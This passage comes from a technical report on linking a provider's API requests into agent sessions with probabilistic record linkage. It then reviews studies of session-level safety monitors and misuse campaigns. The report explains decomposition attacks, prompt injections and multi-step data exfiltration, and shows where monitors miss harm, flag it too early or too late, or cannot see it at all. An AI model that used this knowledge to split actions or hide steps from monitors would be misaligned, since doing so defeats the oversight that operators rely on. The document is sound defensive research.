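A provider should still expect many chains to have no missing predecessor. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok services that already had instrumentation. In a 2025 snapshot, 673 of 1,133 services were losing the link between some requests. Of the 1,088 calls the researchers examined that had no apparent predecessor, 16% were continuations that had lost their link, while 53% were unrelated to a user's request or deliberately separate. Most of the others came from configuration or labeling problems. They could test whether a call belonged to a request by replaying the traffic and checking whether the call happened again. A model provider can't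 normally rerun a customer's agent, so it has to judge from the log.

### Joining the three chains

In the payment-software example, the three chains are M1 to M4, A1 to A3, and M5 to M6. Suppose M2 arrives at 10:00:10, A1 at 10:00:25, A3 at 10:01:05, M4 at 10:01:20, and M5 at 10:02:15.

M5 is a good candidate to follow M4. It comes 55 seconds later under the same key, and its summary mentions the same shop, payment software and test results. The model replied to M4 with a tool call, and no request that extends M4 contains a result for that call. The rule from Ning and colleagues would probably join the two. But its 10-minute limit would have kept them apart if the developer had gone to lunch before letting the agent continue.

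A1 is harder to link to M1's session by subject. A1 is about old test results, while the latest request in the main session, M2, is mainly about payment code, so the score could fall below 0.5. Timing helps more, because the subagent's requests all fall between M2 and M4, and M4 contains a report on test results. A real-time monitor has to assign A1 to a session almost a minute before that report arrives, but someone analyzing the log later can use the report. The copied instruction in A1 could then confirm the link.

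Now suppose the agent belongs to a customer of a reseller that sends all its traffic through one account. At 10:01:40, another shop using the same coding framework asks its agent to upgrade its payment software. This request, N1, arrives 20 seconds after M4 and 35 seconds before M5. Like M1, it opens with the framework's 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions.

N1 is similar in subject to the main session and closer in time to M4 than M5 is. A rule that compares whole prompts could easily add N1 to the session and then add M5 as well. The resulting record would show one agent reading one company's payment code and then changing another's, which a monitor might mistake for an intrusion. TraceWeaver would allow M4 only one successor, which prevents the double match, but that successor might be N1, leaving M5 on its own.

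Separate accounts would prevent this mistake if the provider compared requests only within each account, but the provider would then miss any subagents that run under their own accounts.

A busy account would have far more candidates than these two. Microsoft's research agent started about one new session per second on average. At that rate, about 55 other sessions would begin between M4 and M5, all with the same framework text. The details that distinguish them are likely to be short, such as the folder path or the name of the shop. If M5's summary kept the path and N1 contained a different one, a method could place both requests correctly by giving the path more weight than the 5,000 shared tokens.

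## Probabilistic record linkage and its errors

A provider that gives a folder path more weight than shared framework text has to decide how much more. Statistics offices faced a similar problem when matching records of the same person across two files, such as a population register and a hospital's list of patients. The files often had no ID number in common, people moved house, and clerks misspelled names. The standard solution, probabilistic record linkage, comes from *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969), written at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics.

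### The Fellegi-Sunter model

The method compares two records field by field. For each possible result, such as "the surnames agree", it uses two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance of that result when both records describe the same person. For surname agreement, this is below one because of misspellings and name changes. The u-probability is the chance of the same result when the records describe different people, who may share a surname by coincidence. The ratio m/u, known as the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result favors a match.

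Agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence that two records belong to the same person than agreement on a common one. Suppose a share f of the population has a certain surname. Ignoring errors, two records of the same person both carry that surname with probability f, and two records of different people both carry it with probability f². Agreement on the surname is therefore 1/f times as likely for records of the same person, which is 100 times for a surname held by one person in 100 and 50,000 times for one held by one person in 50,000.

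If the fields are independent, their ratios can simply be multiplied. Fellegi and Sunter add the logarithms, which comes to the same thing. Multiplying the result by the prior odds, meaning the odds of a match before any comparison, gives the posterior odds:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × (m1/u1) × (m2/u2) × ...
probability    = posterior odds / (1 + posterior odds)
```

In an invented example, an account sends 500 requests a minute, and the provider looks for the direct predecessor of a new request among the 10,000 that arrived in the previous 20 minutes. One of them is correct, so the prior odds for any candidate are about 1 to 10,000. The provider compares three details:

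| Detail | m | u | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set of tools | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 |
| Arrival within a minute | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Same rare file path | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 6,000 |

If a candidate has the same tools and arrived within a minute, the posterior odds are 95 × 18 / 10,000, or 0.171, which is a probability of about 15%. The probability is this low because about 100 of the 10,000 unrelated candidates have the same tools, and about five of those also arrived within the last minute. The true predecessor is therefore one of roughly six matching candidates. If the two requests also share the rare file path, the odds rise to 1,026 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%.

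Timing becomes a weaker clue as traffic grows. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes a tool that records agents' calls. To catch links that developers forgot to mark, the tool checks whether another call finished in the 20 milliseconds before a new one started. At 25 calls per second, the average rate of Microsoft's research agent, at least one unrelated call would finish in that window about 39% of the time, assuming calls finish at random.

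### Two thresholds and a review zone

Fellegi and Sunter's method links a pair if its ratio is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the ratio is below a lower one, and otherwise labels it a "possible link", which a person has to review. The user sets what share of non-matching pairs the method may wrongly link and what share of matching pairs it may wrongly reject.

Fellegi and Sunter prove that no rule with the same error levels leaves fewer pairs to review than theirs. Linking every pair with a given comparison result adds true matches in proportion to m, the probability of that result among true matches, and false ones in proportion to u, its probability among non-matches. Linking pairs with the highest ratio of m to u first therefore gives the most true matches for a given number of false ones.

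This proof does not depend on prior odds, because each error level is a share of either the matching pairs or the non-matching pairs. But prior odds matter a great deal in practice. In the example, a rule that accepted any recently arrived candidate with the same tools would wrongly link only 0.05% of unrelated pairs, which is still five wrong links for every new request. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of the field, finds the method easier to interpret through the posterior probability of a match, which takes the prior odds into account.

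Suppose the provider links pairs whose match probability is at least 99% and rejects those below 1%. The table shows how these thresholds classify the true predecessor and the 10,000 unrelated candidates.

| What agrees | Match probability | Share of true predecessors | Unrelated candidates per new request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, arrival and path | 99.9% | 51.3% | 0.0005 | link |
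| Tools and path | 86% | 5.7% | 0.01 | review |
| Arrival and path | 35% | 2.7% | 0.05 | review |
| Tools and arrival | 6% | 34.2% | 5 | review |
| One detail or none | 0.3% or less | 6.1% | about 9,995 | reject |

The 6% for tools and arrival is lower than the earlier 15% because the provider has now compared the paths and found that they differ.

The automatic links are very reliable, with about one false link per 2,000 requests, but they include only half of the true predecessors. The review zone is impractical because it contains 5.5 pairs per request, or more than 2,700 a minute, and nearly all of them are wrong. Raising the lower threshold to 10% would cut this to about one pair for every seven requests, but the method would reject 40% of the true predecessors. Fellegi and Sunter warned that linkage is "of doubtful utility" when many pairs need review. They had clerks with paper files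 in mind. A provider might use a language model instead, but it would have to find details that the three comparisons missed.

The provider also needs realistic values for m and u. It can estimate u from random pairs of requests, since nearly all of these are unrelated. To estimate m, it needs pairs that it knows belong together. Agents that send session identifiers, such as Claude Code, could supply these pairs, but the resulting m values might be wrong for agents that behave differently. Fellegi and Sunter also give a way to estimate both m and u from unlabeled files if the records have at least three independent fields.

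### Blocking

Two files of 100,000 records each form 10 billion possible pairs, far too many for the computers of 1969 to compare. Fellegi and Sunter therefore recommend blocking, which means dividing the files into groups, such as people whose surnames sound alike, and comparing records only within a group. The method automatically rejects every pair from different groups, which can only reduce the number of false links and increase the number of missed ones.

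The 20-minute limit in the example is a form of blocking. The 17 million calls from Microsoft's research agent form about 145 trillion pairs. Comparing each call only with those from the previous 20 minutes would reduce this to about 500 billion and improve the prior odds by removing unrelated candidates. However, it would miss every link where the wait was longer than 20 minutes, which is about 1% of that agent's gaps.

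A poor choice of blocks can do much more damage. In the payment-software example, where the subagent has its own key, grouping by key would rule out half of the 36 true pairs before any comparison. Grouping by account would keep all 36 if one account holds both keys. A provider could also run a second round that ignores keys and compares only requests that share a rare file path.

### Why shared frameworks break the model

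Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the fields are independent within each class of pairs. For unrelated people, this means that sharing a surname by chance does not make them more likely to share an address by chance. For unrelated agents, the assumption often fails because a framework supplies several details at once. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, recorded agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Every session started with the same tool definitions, about 17,000 tokens long, followed by a nearly identical system prompt.

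Suppose the provider in the example adds "same system prompt" as another field, also with an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.01. If the framework always supplies the tools and prompt together, the prompt adds no information beyond the tools. The formula still multiplies the odds by 95, which raises the probability for a candidate with the same tools, the same prompt and a recent arrival from 15% to 94%.

Even the rare file path can be weaker evidence than its u of 0.0001 suggests, because that figure is an average over all unrelated pairs. If the agents' framework creates the folder, unrelated agents may share the path only when they also have the same tools. In that case, 1% of the unrelated pairs that agree on tools also share the path, and its ratio is 60 instead of 6,000. The probability that a link is correct after all three agreements then falls from 99.9% to 91%, so about one link in 11 is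 false, instead of one in 1,000.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would be "quite robust" to such dependence if the records contained enough identifying information, though they accepted that the weights would lose their meaning as probabilities. Agent requests may not meet that condition, because they may contain thousands of shared tokens and only one or two distinctive details. The model allows related fields to be combined, so a provider could treat tools and system prompt as a single "same framework" field.

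A more ambitious approach models the dependence directly. According to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016), a model that allows every possible dependence usually has too many unknowns to estimate, but log-linear models can include some dependences. To choose which to include, the provider would have to know which details tend to occur together, and this changes whenever a popular framework changes.

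### Measuring false merges and false splits

Accuracy is a poor measure of a linkage method. At prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a method that never links anything classifies about 99.99% of pairs correctly. Researchers therefore usually report pairwise precision and pairwise recall. Precision is the share of pairs placed in the same group that belong together, and false merges reduce it. Recall is the share of pairs belonging together that the method places in the same group, and false splits reduce it.

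The first provider's log in the payment-software example contains nine requests, which form 36 pairs. All nine belong to one trajectory, so all 36 are true pairs. Matching repeated text produced three chains: M1 to M4 (six pairs), A1 to A3 (three pairs) and M5 to M6 (one pair). The method recovers 10 of the 36 pairs, a recall of 28%. It makes no false merges, so its precision is 100%. If the aim is only to reconstruct sessions, there are 18 true pairs and recall is 56%.

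Pairwise measures give large groups a lot of weight. In a log with one trajectory of 100 requests and 100 trajectories of two requests each, a method that reconstructs the large one perfectly and splits all the others has a pairwise recall of 98%. The simplest cluster-level measure is the share of true groups that the method reproduces exactly, which here is only one in 101. For the payment-software log, this share is zero out of one for trajectories and one out of two for sessions, because only the subagent's session is complete.

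### How errors add up

A method can find most links and still fail to reconstruct most long chains in full. A chain of 20 requests has 19 links, so a method that finds each one independently with probability 0.95 recovers the whole chain with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. The coding sessions collected by Zhu and colleagues averaged about 84 requests. The method would recover a whole chain of that length 1.4% of the time, or 43% of the time if it found each link with probability 0.99.

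A monitor may not need the whole chain. If each link has a 0.95 probability of being correct, two steps ten links apart remain connected about 60% of the time, which could be enough to notice that one depends on the other.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because failures cluster around compaction and subagents. More short chains therefore stay intact than calculated, while long, complicated ones still break. Even a few missing links can greatly reduce pairwise recall. The Claude Code task in *QwenGyre* has 636 requests on ten paths. A method that kept each path intact but failed to connect them would miss only nine of the 635 links needed to join all the requests, but its pairwise recall would be about 10% if the paths were equally long.

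The Fellegi-Sunter method judges each pair of records separately, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) notes that it often links several records to the same one. The simplest way to turn such links into groups is to treat them as transitive, so if A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A belongs with C. A single wrong link between two groups then merges all their records.

Suppose the other shop's agent sends six requests, N1 to N6. The method links these six correctly but also links M4 to N1. This error merges M1 to M4 and N1 to N6 into one group with 24 false pairs, and precision over the whole log falls from 100% to 51%.

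On a busy account, false links can join many unrelated sessions into one group. Suppose an account has 1,000 unrelated sessions, and a method wrongly links any two of them with a probability of 1 in 2,000, independently of its other errors. Each session then has half a false link on average, and the groups stay small. If the probability is 1 in 500, each session has two false links on average. A standard result about random networks implies that about 80% of the sessions then end up in a single group, even though the method judges 99.8% of unrelated pairs correctly.

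Restricting the links can prevent some of this. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) mentions a version of the Fellegi-Sunter rule, published by Jaro in 1989, that matches each record with at most one other. For agents, a sensible equivalent is to give each request at most one direct predecessor. Also limiting each request to one successor would wrongly separate forks. A provider could also compare a new request with several members of a group before adding it, so that one accidental resemblance isn't enough to include it.

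### What researchers have measured

Computer-assisted linkage of records about people can be very accurate. *Record Linkage*, a set of training slides from Eustat, the Basque statistics office, gives a false match rate of 5% when 3,000 clerks did all the matching over six months. In a 1990 operation, a computer matched 75% of the records, 200 clerks finished the work in six weeks, and the false match rate was 0.2%. These figures are old and leave out missed matches. Records about people also tend to contain names and birth dates, which an agent's requests may lack.

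No published study appears to have measured, against known labels, how often a method wrongly merges or splits agents' requests when it joins them into sessions or trajectories. In the nearest attempt, *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) matched records from a gateway, a proxy that an agent's requests pass through, with the transcripts that coding agents save on a developer's computer. Their tool links two records if the times are close and the model names and token counts agree. They say they have not measured its error rate, and they call measuring false, missed and ambiguous matches an open problem.

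Their data also show that an obvious field to compare, the model name, can differ between records of the same request. In a controlled trace of 60 requests, the gateway listed the model that had answered, MiniMax-M2.7, while the transcript listed the model that the agent had asked for, claude-sonnet-4-6, so the names would differ for all 60 true pairs.

Other studies of labeled agent data address different problems. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a classifier that identified, with 86.7% accuracy, which of 50 agents had produced some encrypted traffic, but it does not identify the individual run. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) starts with complete sessions and tests methods for linking them to simulated attack campaigns. *AgentTrails* (2026) covers the dependencies between steps within a known trace. Its researchers hand-labeled 234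 dependencies in 10 traces and say that the field still needs proper benchmarks.

Gretz and colleagues have released data that could be used to test request linkage, with 10,056 agent sessions and 241,674 model calls, including the full text and session identifiers. A tester could hide the identifiers, mix the calls together and count how many links a method gets right. The researchers infer which calls depend on which by looking for an earlier reply inside a later request. If that fails, they choose the closest earlier call that had already finished. They evaluate how well replayed sessions reproduce the original load, which does not establish that the inferred links are correct. The data also don't record which agent started which, so they would be of little use for testing links to subagents.

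Results from such a test might not carry over to a provider's own traffic. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), which covers matching online accounts that belong to the same person, treats performance as a function of how many accounts have a match at all. The accuracy of links between requests similarly depends on how many requests have a predecessor. Suppose a method correctly links 90% of requests that have a predecessor, wrongly links 5% of those that have none, and makes no other false links. If 90% of requests have a predecessor, 99.4% of the method's links are correct. If only 10% of requests have one, 67% of the links are correct.

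Tracing requests between software services is probably the closest problem with measured error rates. Ashok and colleagues recovered 93% of traces correctly on test applications and showed that imperfect traces were good enough to identify which service was slowing down a group of requests. A few wrong traces do little harm to this kind of comparison because they are mixed in with many correct ones.

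Other statistics are more fragile. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) estimated how many of an agent's actions were missing from all three incomplete logs. If the logs have most of their entries in common, few actions are likely to be missing from all of them. Theodoro simulated the loss of log entries many times and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true number of actions.

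When entries were matched by exact identifiers, the interval contained the true value in about 95% of the simulations, both for an agent handling customer tickets and for one handling infrastructure tickets. When they were matched by what each action did, the rate fell to 89% for customer tickets and 40% for infrastructure tickets, because the matching treated different actions with the same effect as one action, which distorted the overlap. Nothing in the output revealed the problem. For customer tickets, an initial test gave an acceptable 94%, and the weakness appeared only when Theodoro repeated the test with 30 new sets of simulated losses.

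### When the log cannot settle the question

Better statistics cannot recover information missing from the log. In another invented example, two agents run on the same account and framework. One has read customers' payment records, and the other has read a public price list. At the same moment, each starts a subagent with the instruction to upload the finished report to the address in a settings file. One subagent finds an address inside the company, and the other an outside address. Both main agents then receive the word "done" at the same time.

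Either the payment records left the company or the price list did. If both groupings would produce this log equally often, the likelihood ratio between them is one, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The provider may believe that companies send price lists to outsiders more often than payment records, but that belief is about agents in general, and the log adds no evidence about which was sent here. No algorithm can choose between the two groupings from the log alone, even with a more capable model or more computation.

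Fellegi and Sunter recognized that two different people can have identical records, either through errors or because the records contain too few details. Agent software can have a similar problem. The Cloud Clockwork's *Conversation Persistence*, the documentation of a small software project, warns that the project's fallback method will merge two conversations if they have the same system prompt and first user message. Such conversations are impossible to distinguish only when nothing else in the log, such as their later messages, differs between them.

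The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of agents. Five main agents and five subagents that fit equally well can be paired in 120 ways, and a random pairing gets one of the five pairs right on average. If each subagent's requests included its parent's identifier, only one of the 120 pairings would remain possible.

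## What monitoring a whole session catches

Even if the provider has linked an agent's requests without any errors, checking each tool call separately is simpler and cheaper than reading the whole session. Reading the sequence is worthwhile only if some problems don't show in any single step.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. An agent searches for a strategy document, looks up a contact and sends an email with an attachment. Each step is routine, but the document is confidential and the contact works for a possible competitor, so together the steps leak company secrets. A monitor that reads the email call alone may see only a file name and an address.

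Other problems are obvious from one call. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists an alert for any command that searches for passwords or private keys, whatever the agent did before. For many other failures, one call is only sometimes enough. *UniGuard* (2026) describes test cases with incorrect tool arguments, skipped workflow steps, and sessions that start safely and end unsafely. A wrong argument may be visible in the call that contains it, but a monitor must check the earlier steps to detect a skipped approval.

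### Three kinds of monitor

The table compares per-call monitors with the two main kinds of sequence-level monitor.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it runs | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call | The current message or tool call | At each step | A score for that step |
| Whole-transcript | Everything so far, or the finished session | At each step, or once at the end | A score for the latest action or the whole session |
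| Running-state | Its own notes, the last step and the next planned action | At each step | Updated notes and a decision, often with a reason |

For a provider, the first two overlap, because a stateless request already includes the earlier conversation. Most of the studies below compare monitors that read one message with monitors that read the full history. They measure how much the history helps, but a provider receives some of that history without linking requests.

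Rereading the history at every step takes a lot of compute, because the total text read grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it does for the agent's own requests. A running-state monitor avoids this by keeping its notes short.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues built ShadowMem, a running-state monitor. After each step, a small language model updates a short text with anything relevant to security. The same model then reads this text and the agent's next planned action, and approves or blocks the action. In the office example, ShadowMem recorded that the document was confidential and the contact was an outsider. It allowed the search and the lookup but blocked the email.

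In a test with attacks built from harmless-looking tool calls, 8.3% of attacks succeeded against ShadowMem, a monitor that keeps notes on the session, and the agent could still complete 94.4% of harmless tasks. When the same model was trained to judge the raw history instead, 16.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.8% of harmless tasks. ShadowMem also used about half as many tokens. However, only 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks were left for testing after training, so these gaps amount to three or four attacks at most and three harmless tasks. Training mattered more than the design, since ShadowMem without training blocked every task, including the harmless ones.

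### The DecomposedHarm study

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper by Chen, Joshi and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, is about users who split a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. The researchers compiled DecomposedHarm, which has 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version split this way. Against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average.

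Their monitor is a cheap language model with a carefully written prompt. It reads each new request together with all the earlier ones and judges their combined effect. The best version defended successfully in 93% of cases. It outperformed Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, while cutting costs by 90% and latency by half. The monitors also remained robust when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks and used automated attacks. They conclude that defending against such attacks is "surprisingly easy" with this kind of monitor.

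That conclusion depends partly on the scoring. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), DecomposedHarm counts a flag as correct if it comes at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged the first request of a harmful task would get full credit, even if that request gave no sign of harm. The monitor also reads the user's requests but not the agent's actions, so it can't detect whether the agent complied.

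### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether monitors raise the alarm at the right time. It contains about 6,200 traces, which are transcripts of an agent's work. Some are based on DecomposedHarm's agent tasks, and others contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the tools' results.

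Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes with the tool call that carries out the overall goal. Only a first flag inside this window counts. In one transcript of 72 messages, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag on message 71 would come too late to prevent the harm.

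They tested 17 monitor configurations, most of which score messages from 1 to 10 and raise a flag when the score reaches a threshold. One of their measures is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher top score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the monitor ranks every harmful transcript above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC doesn't measure when the monitor raises the flag.

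The table shows results for four monitors that use Gemma 4. Recall and timing are measured at a false positive rate of up to 10%, and "in window" is the share of harmful transcripts where the first flag came at the right time.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: AUC | Recall | In window | Injections: AUC | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
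| Full history, overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none | none |
| Full history, agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes selected from the history, agent's behavior | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

The per-call monitor in the first row does surprisingly well on tasks that are supposed to look harmless step by step. One likely reason is that 91% of the harmful split tasks contain at least one concretely harmful action, according to the AI model that labeled the transcripts. Still, among monitors that judge the agent's action, reading the full history reduces the share of missed split tasks from 22% to 6%, and the share of missed injections from about 18% to 0.3%.

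The monitor that judges overall intent fails on injections because the harmless transcripts also contain malicious instructions, which the agent reads and ignores. A monitor can tell these transcripts from the harmful ones by judging the agent's actions, but not by looking for harmful content, since the same text appears in both. In the table, "none" means that no threshold kept the intent monitor's false positive rate within 10%.

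On split tasks, even the best monitor flagged only half of the harmful transcripts inside the window. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a forged document, which they had deliberately labeled as coming before the window. Only one of the 21 had no reasonable basis. The labels are also imprecise. When a second AI model labeled 40 transcripts, its starting message matched the original label exactly in 67.5% of them.

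Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the monitor is for. *DreamGuard*'s (2026) measure counts an intervention as timely only if it comes strictly before the first hazardous step. If both measures placed the start of harm at the same step, no flag could satisfy both. Many test sets can't be used to judge whether a flag came too early. *ATBench* (2026), for example, labels complete trajectories as safe or unsafe, but not individual steps.

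The false positive rate is a more serious problem for a provider. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful. A monitor with 94% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag 94 harmful sessions and 9,990 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A stricter threshold may not help. Pramod and colleagues tried to limit the false positive rate to 2% for the first three monitors in the table. In five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type, no threshold met that limit, because too many harmless transcripts had the highest score.

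Refusals cause more false alarms. The benchmark includes copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies because of something earlier in the session. These flags are errors if the aim is to stop an agent from causing harm, but a provider investigating a customer might still want to know about the attempt.

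### Evidence from distant steps

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three patterns that make harm hard to find in a long trajectory. Evidence can be sparse, with a few warning signs among many harmless steps. It can be delayed, with a consequence appearing long after its cause. It can also be compositional, meaning that individually harmless steps are harmful in combination, as in the office example.

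The TRACE monitor reads each trajectory twice. First, a language model processes the whole text followed by 16 extra tokens trained to collect safety-related information from anywhere in the text. The model's internal state at those tokens forms a compact numerical record. Then another copy of the model reads the full text together with this record and estimates the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. Training needs only one label per trajectory, so nobody has to mark the harmful steps.

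Hong and colleagues tested TRACE with four small language models on three benchmarks, and it was the most accurate method in every case. With Qwen3-8B, it was 8.4 percentage points more accurate than ShadowMem (which they call MAGE) on one benchmark, but only 1.2 and 0.8 points more accurate on the other two. The 0.8-point gain was on R-Judge, where transcripts are shorter and there is probably less need to connect distant pieces of evidence.

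The difference was larger in a test that gradually lengthened the text to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's safety rate, the test's measure of success, fell from about 79% to 76%, while ShadowMem's fell from about 78% to 55%. Hong and colleagues think ShadowMem's rate fell further because a running-state monitor has to record details before it's clear which ones will matter. That explanation is plausible, but Wang, Jiang and colleagues found no such decline. In their longest group of attacks, which lasted up to 24 turns, only 7.1% succeeded against ShadowMem. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured length in attack turns and Hong and colleagues measured it in words.

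Even 8,000 words is short for an agent session. The sessions that Gretz and colleagues recorded started with about 17,000 tokens of tool definitions alone. TRACE also works on complete trajectories, and Hong and colleagues leave live monitoring to future work. A person can read ShadowMem's plain-text notes but not TRACE's numerical record, so a provider using TRACE would find it hard to explain to a customer why it had flagged a session.

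### Does more history always help?

A monitor can do worse with more history if it judges the wrong thing. On injections, the monitor that read the full history and judged overall intent had an AUC of 0.52, while the one that read a single message and judged the action had an AUC of 0.92.

Reading the history can also make a monitor's timing worse. The table's timing figures are based on the best threshold for each monitor, chosen using the test results, but a provider would have to choose it in advance. Pramod and colleagues simulated this on split tasks by setting the threshold with a small sample of harmless transcripts and repeating the process 500 times. The monitor that read one message flagged 33% of harmful transcripts inside the window, compared with 26% for the one that read the full history and judged the latest action. The monitor that worked from selected quotes flagged the most,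 at 36%. So it may help to read the whole history but pass on only the relevant parts.

Some problems leave no evidence in the history, however long it is. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the example of an assistant that tells a customer a stored detail, such as a delivery address. If the system has mixed up its records, the address may belong to someone else, but the transcript could look exactly the same. Xu shows that a monitor reading one transcript cannot exceed this limit:

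```
best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2
```

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations that the monitor catches and the share of clean cases that it lets through. TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently transcripts with a violation and those without are distributed. It is 0 if every transcript is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no transcript could occur in both. The best possible balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, when TV is 0, and 75% when TV is 0.5.

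Xu tested this with synthetic agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns in which TV was 0. The average score stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Running the same request again with another customer's data changed, and telling the monitor to compare the two answers, raised balanced accuracy to 90% in short sessions and 86.3% in 16-turn sessions. As sessions got longer, two of the seven models declined by up to 39 points, while the others stayed level or improved. A model provider usually can't rerun a customer's agent, so it would need information from the deployer to catch this kind of problem.

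Monitors also overlook obvious evidence. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked detail was clearly the wrong kind for its field, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged only 60.9% balanced accuracy. Adding one sentence to the instructions, asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, raised the average of seven of these models from 58.9% to 83.8%, which helped them more than a longer transcript did.

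Later steps can change how a monitor should interpret earlier ones. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI judge scored how much each of an agent's actions contributed to its task. Actions moved an average of 3.3 places in the judge's ranking when it could see the whole trajectory, compared with when it couldn't see what followed. In one household task, opening a microwave scored low until the judge saw the agent heat a mug, which raised the score to 0.66. The study measured progress, not safety, but a monitor has the same difficulty with a step that becomes suspicious only later. A live monitor can prevent harm but has to judge without this hindsight, so a provider may want to review finished sessions as well.

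### Loops, drift and accidents

Most agent failures involve no attacker, and reviewing the whole sequence of requests can help catch these too. One retry after an error is normal, but 40 identical retries probably mean the agent is stuck. An agent can also drift from its assignment through a series of small changes that each seem reasonable.

Accidental damage can follow the same pattern as an attack. Suppose the payment-software agent connects to the live customer database to investigate an error and doesn't switch back to the test database. Ten steps later, it runs the usual tests, which begin by deleting all existing records. The test command looks routine on its own, but a monitor that also tracks the earlier connection to the live database could stop it.

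Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview since September 2026, looks for infinite loops, repeated retries, excessive use of computing power and agents that abandon their assigned role, as well as signs of attack. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical tools and small machine learning models first scan the logs for unusual sessions. To keep costs down, only those sessions get a more thorough analysis, which explains its verdict in plain language. A third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. Because the service works from logs, it doesn't slow the agent down, but it may report a problem only after the damage is done. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, it complements a separate Google service that looks for clear signs of an attack,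 such as connections to known malicious addresses.

*Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that manages a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent repeats the same call until it has retrieved the entire catalog. No call produces an error or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. It could be someone copying the catalog or an employee doing a stock check, so it warrants a closer look but doesn't prove misuse. Google's overview gives no detection or false positive rates.

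Google also avoids most of the linkage problem. The product covers only agents that run on Google's own platform, use its development kit and record their prompts, responses and tool calls. Their traces therefore arrive with the steps already connected.

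## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

A monitor can read an entire session and still miss a campaign, which is activity toward one goal across several sessions or accounts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do. The provider could recognize the scheme only by considering many conversations together.

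Linking sessions from the same campaign is harder than joining requests into a session. Successive requests in a session usually repeat the same text, but two sessions from one campaign may have no text, API key or network address in common. The provider also has far more candidates to consider, because the rest of a campaign could be anywhere in its traffic.

### Several sessions under one account

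Linking sessions is simplest when they all belong to the same account, but the provider still has to choose which prompts the monitor reads. An active user may have sent hundreds of prompts, and a monitor that reads only the latest ones will miss an important prompt from last month.

In June 2025, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues proposed keeping a short list of each user's most suspicious prompts instead. A safety classifier scored every prompt, and the list held up to 30 with the highest scores. Whenever the user sent a new prompt, a language model read the list, starting with the most suspicious entry, and labeled the user harmful or harmless.

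They tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts. The list raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller safety model they had trained for the task. The list seems to help most when the model reading it can work out how the prompts fit together. Even so, the false positive rate rose considerably when a user's harmful prompts were a small part of a long history. They also assumed that each user keeps one stable account.

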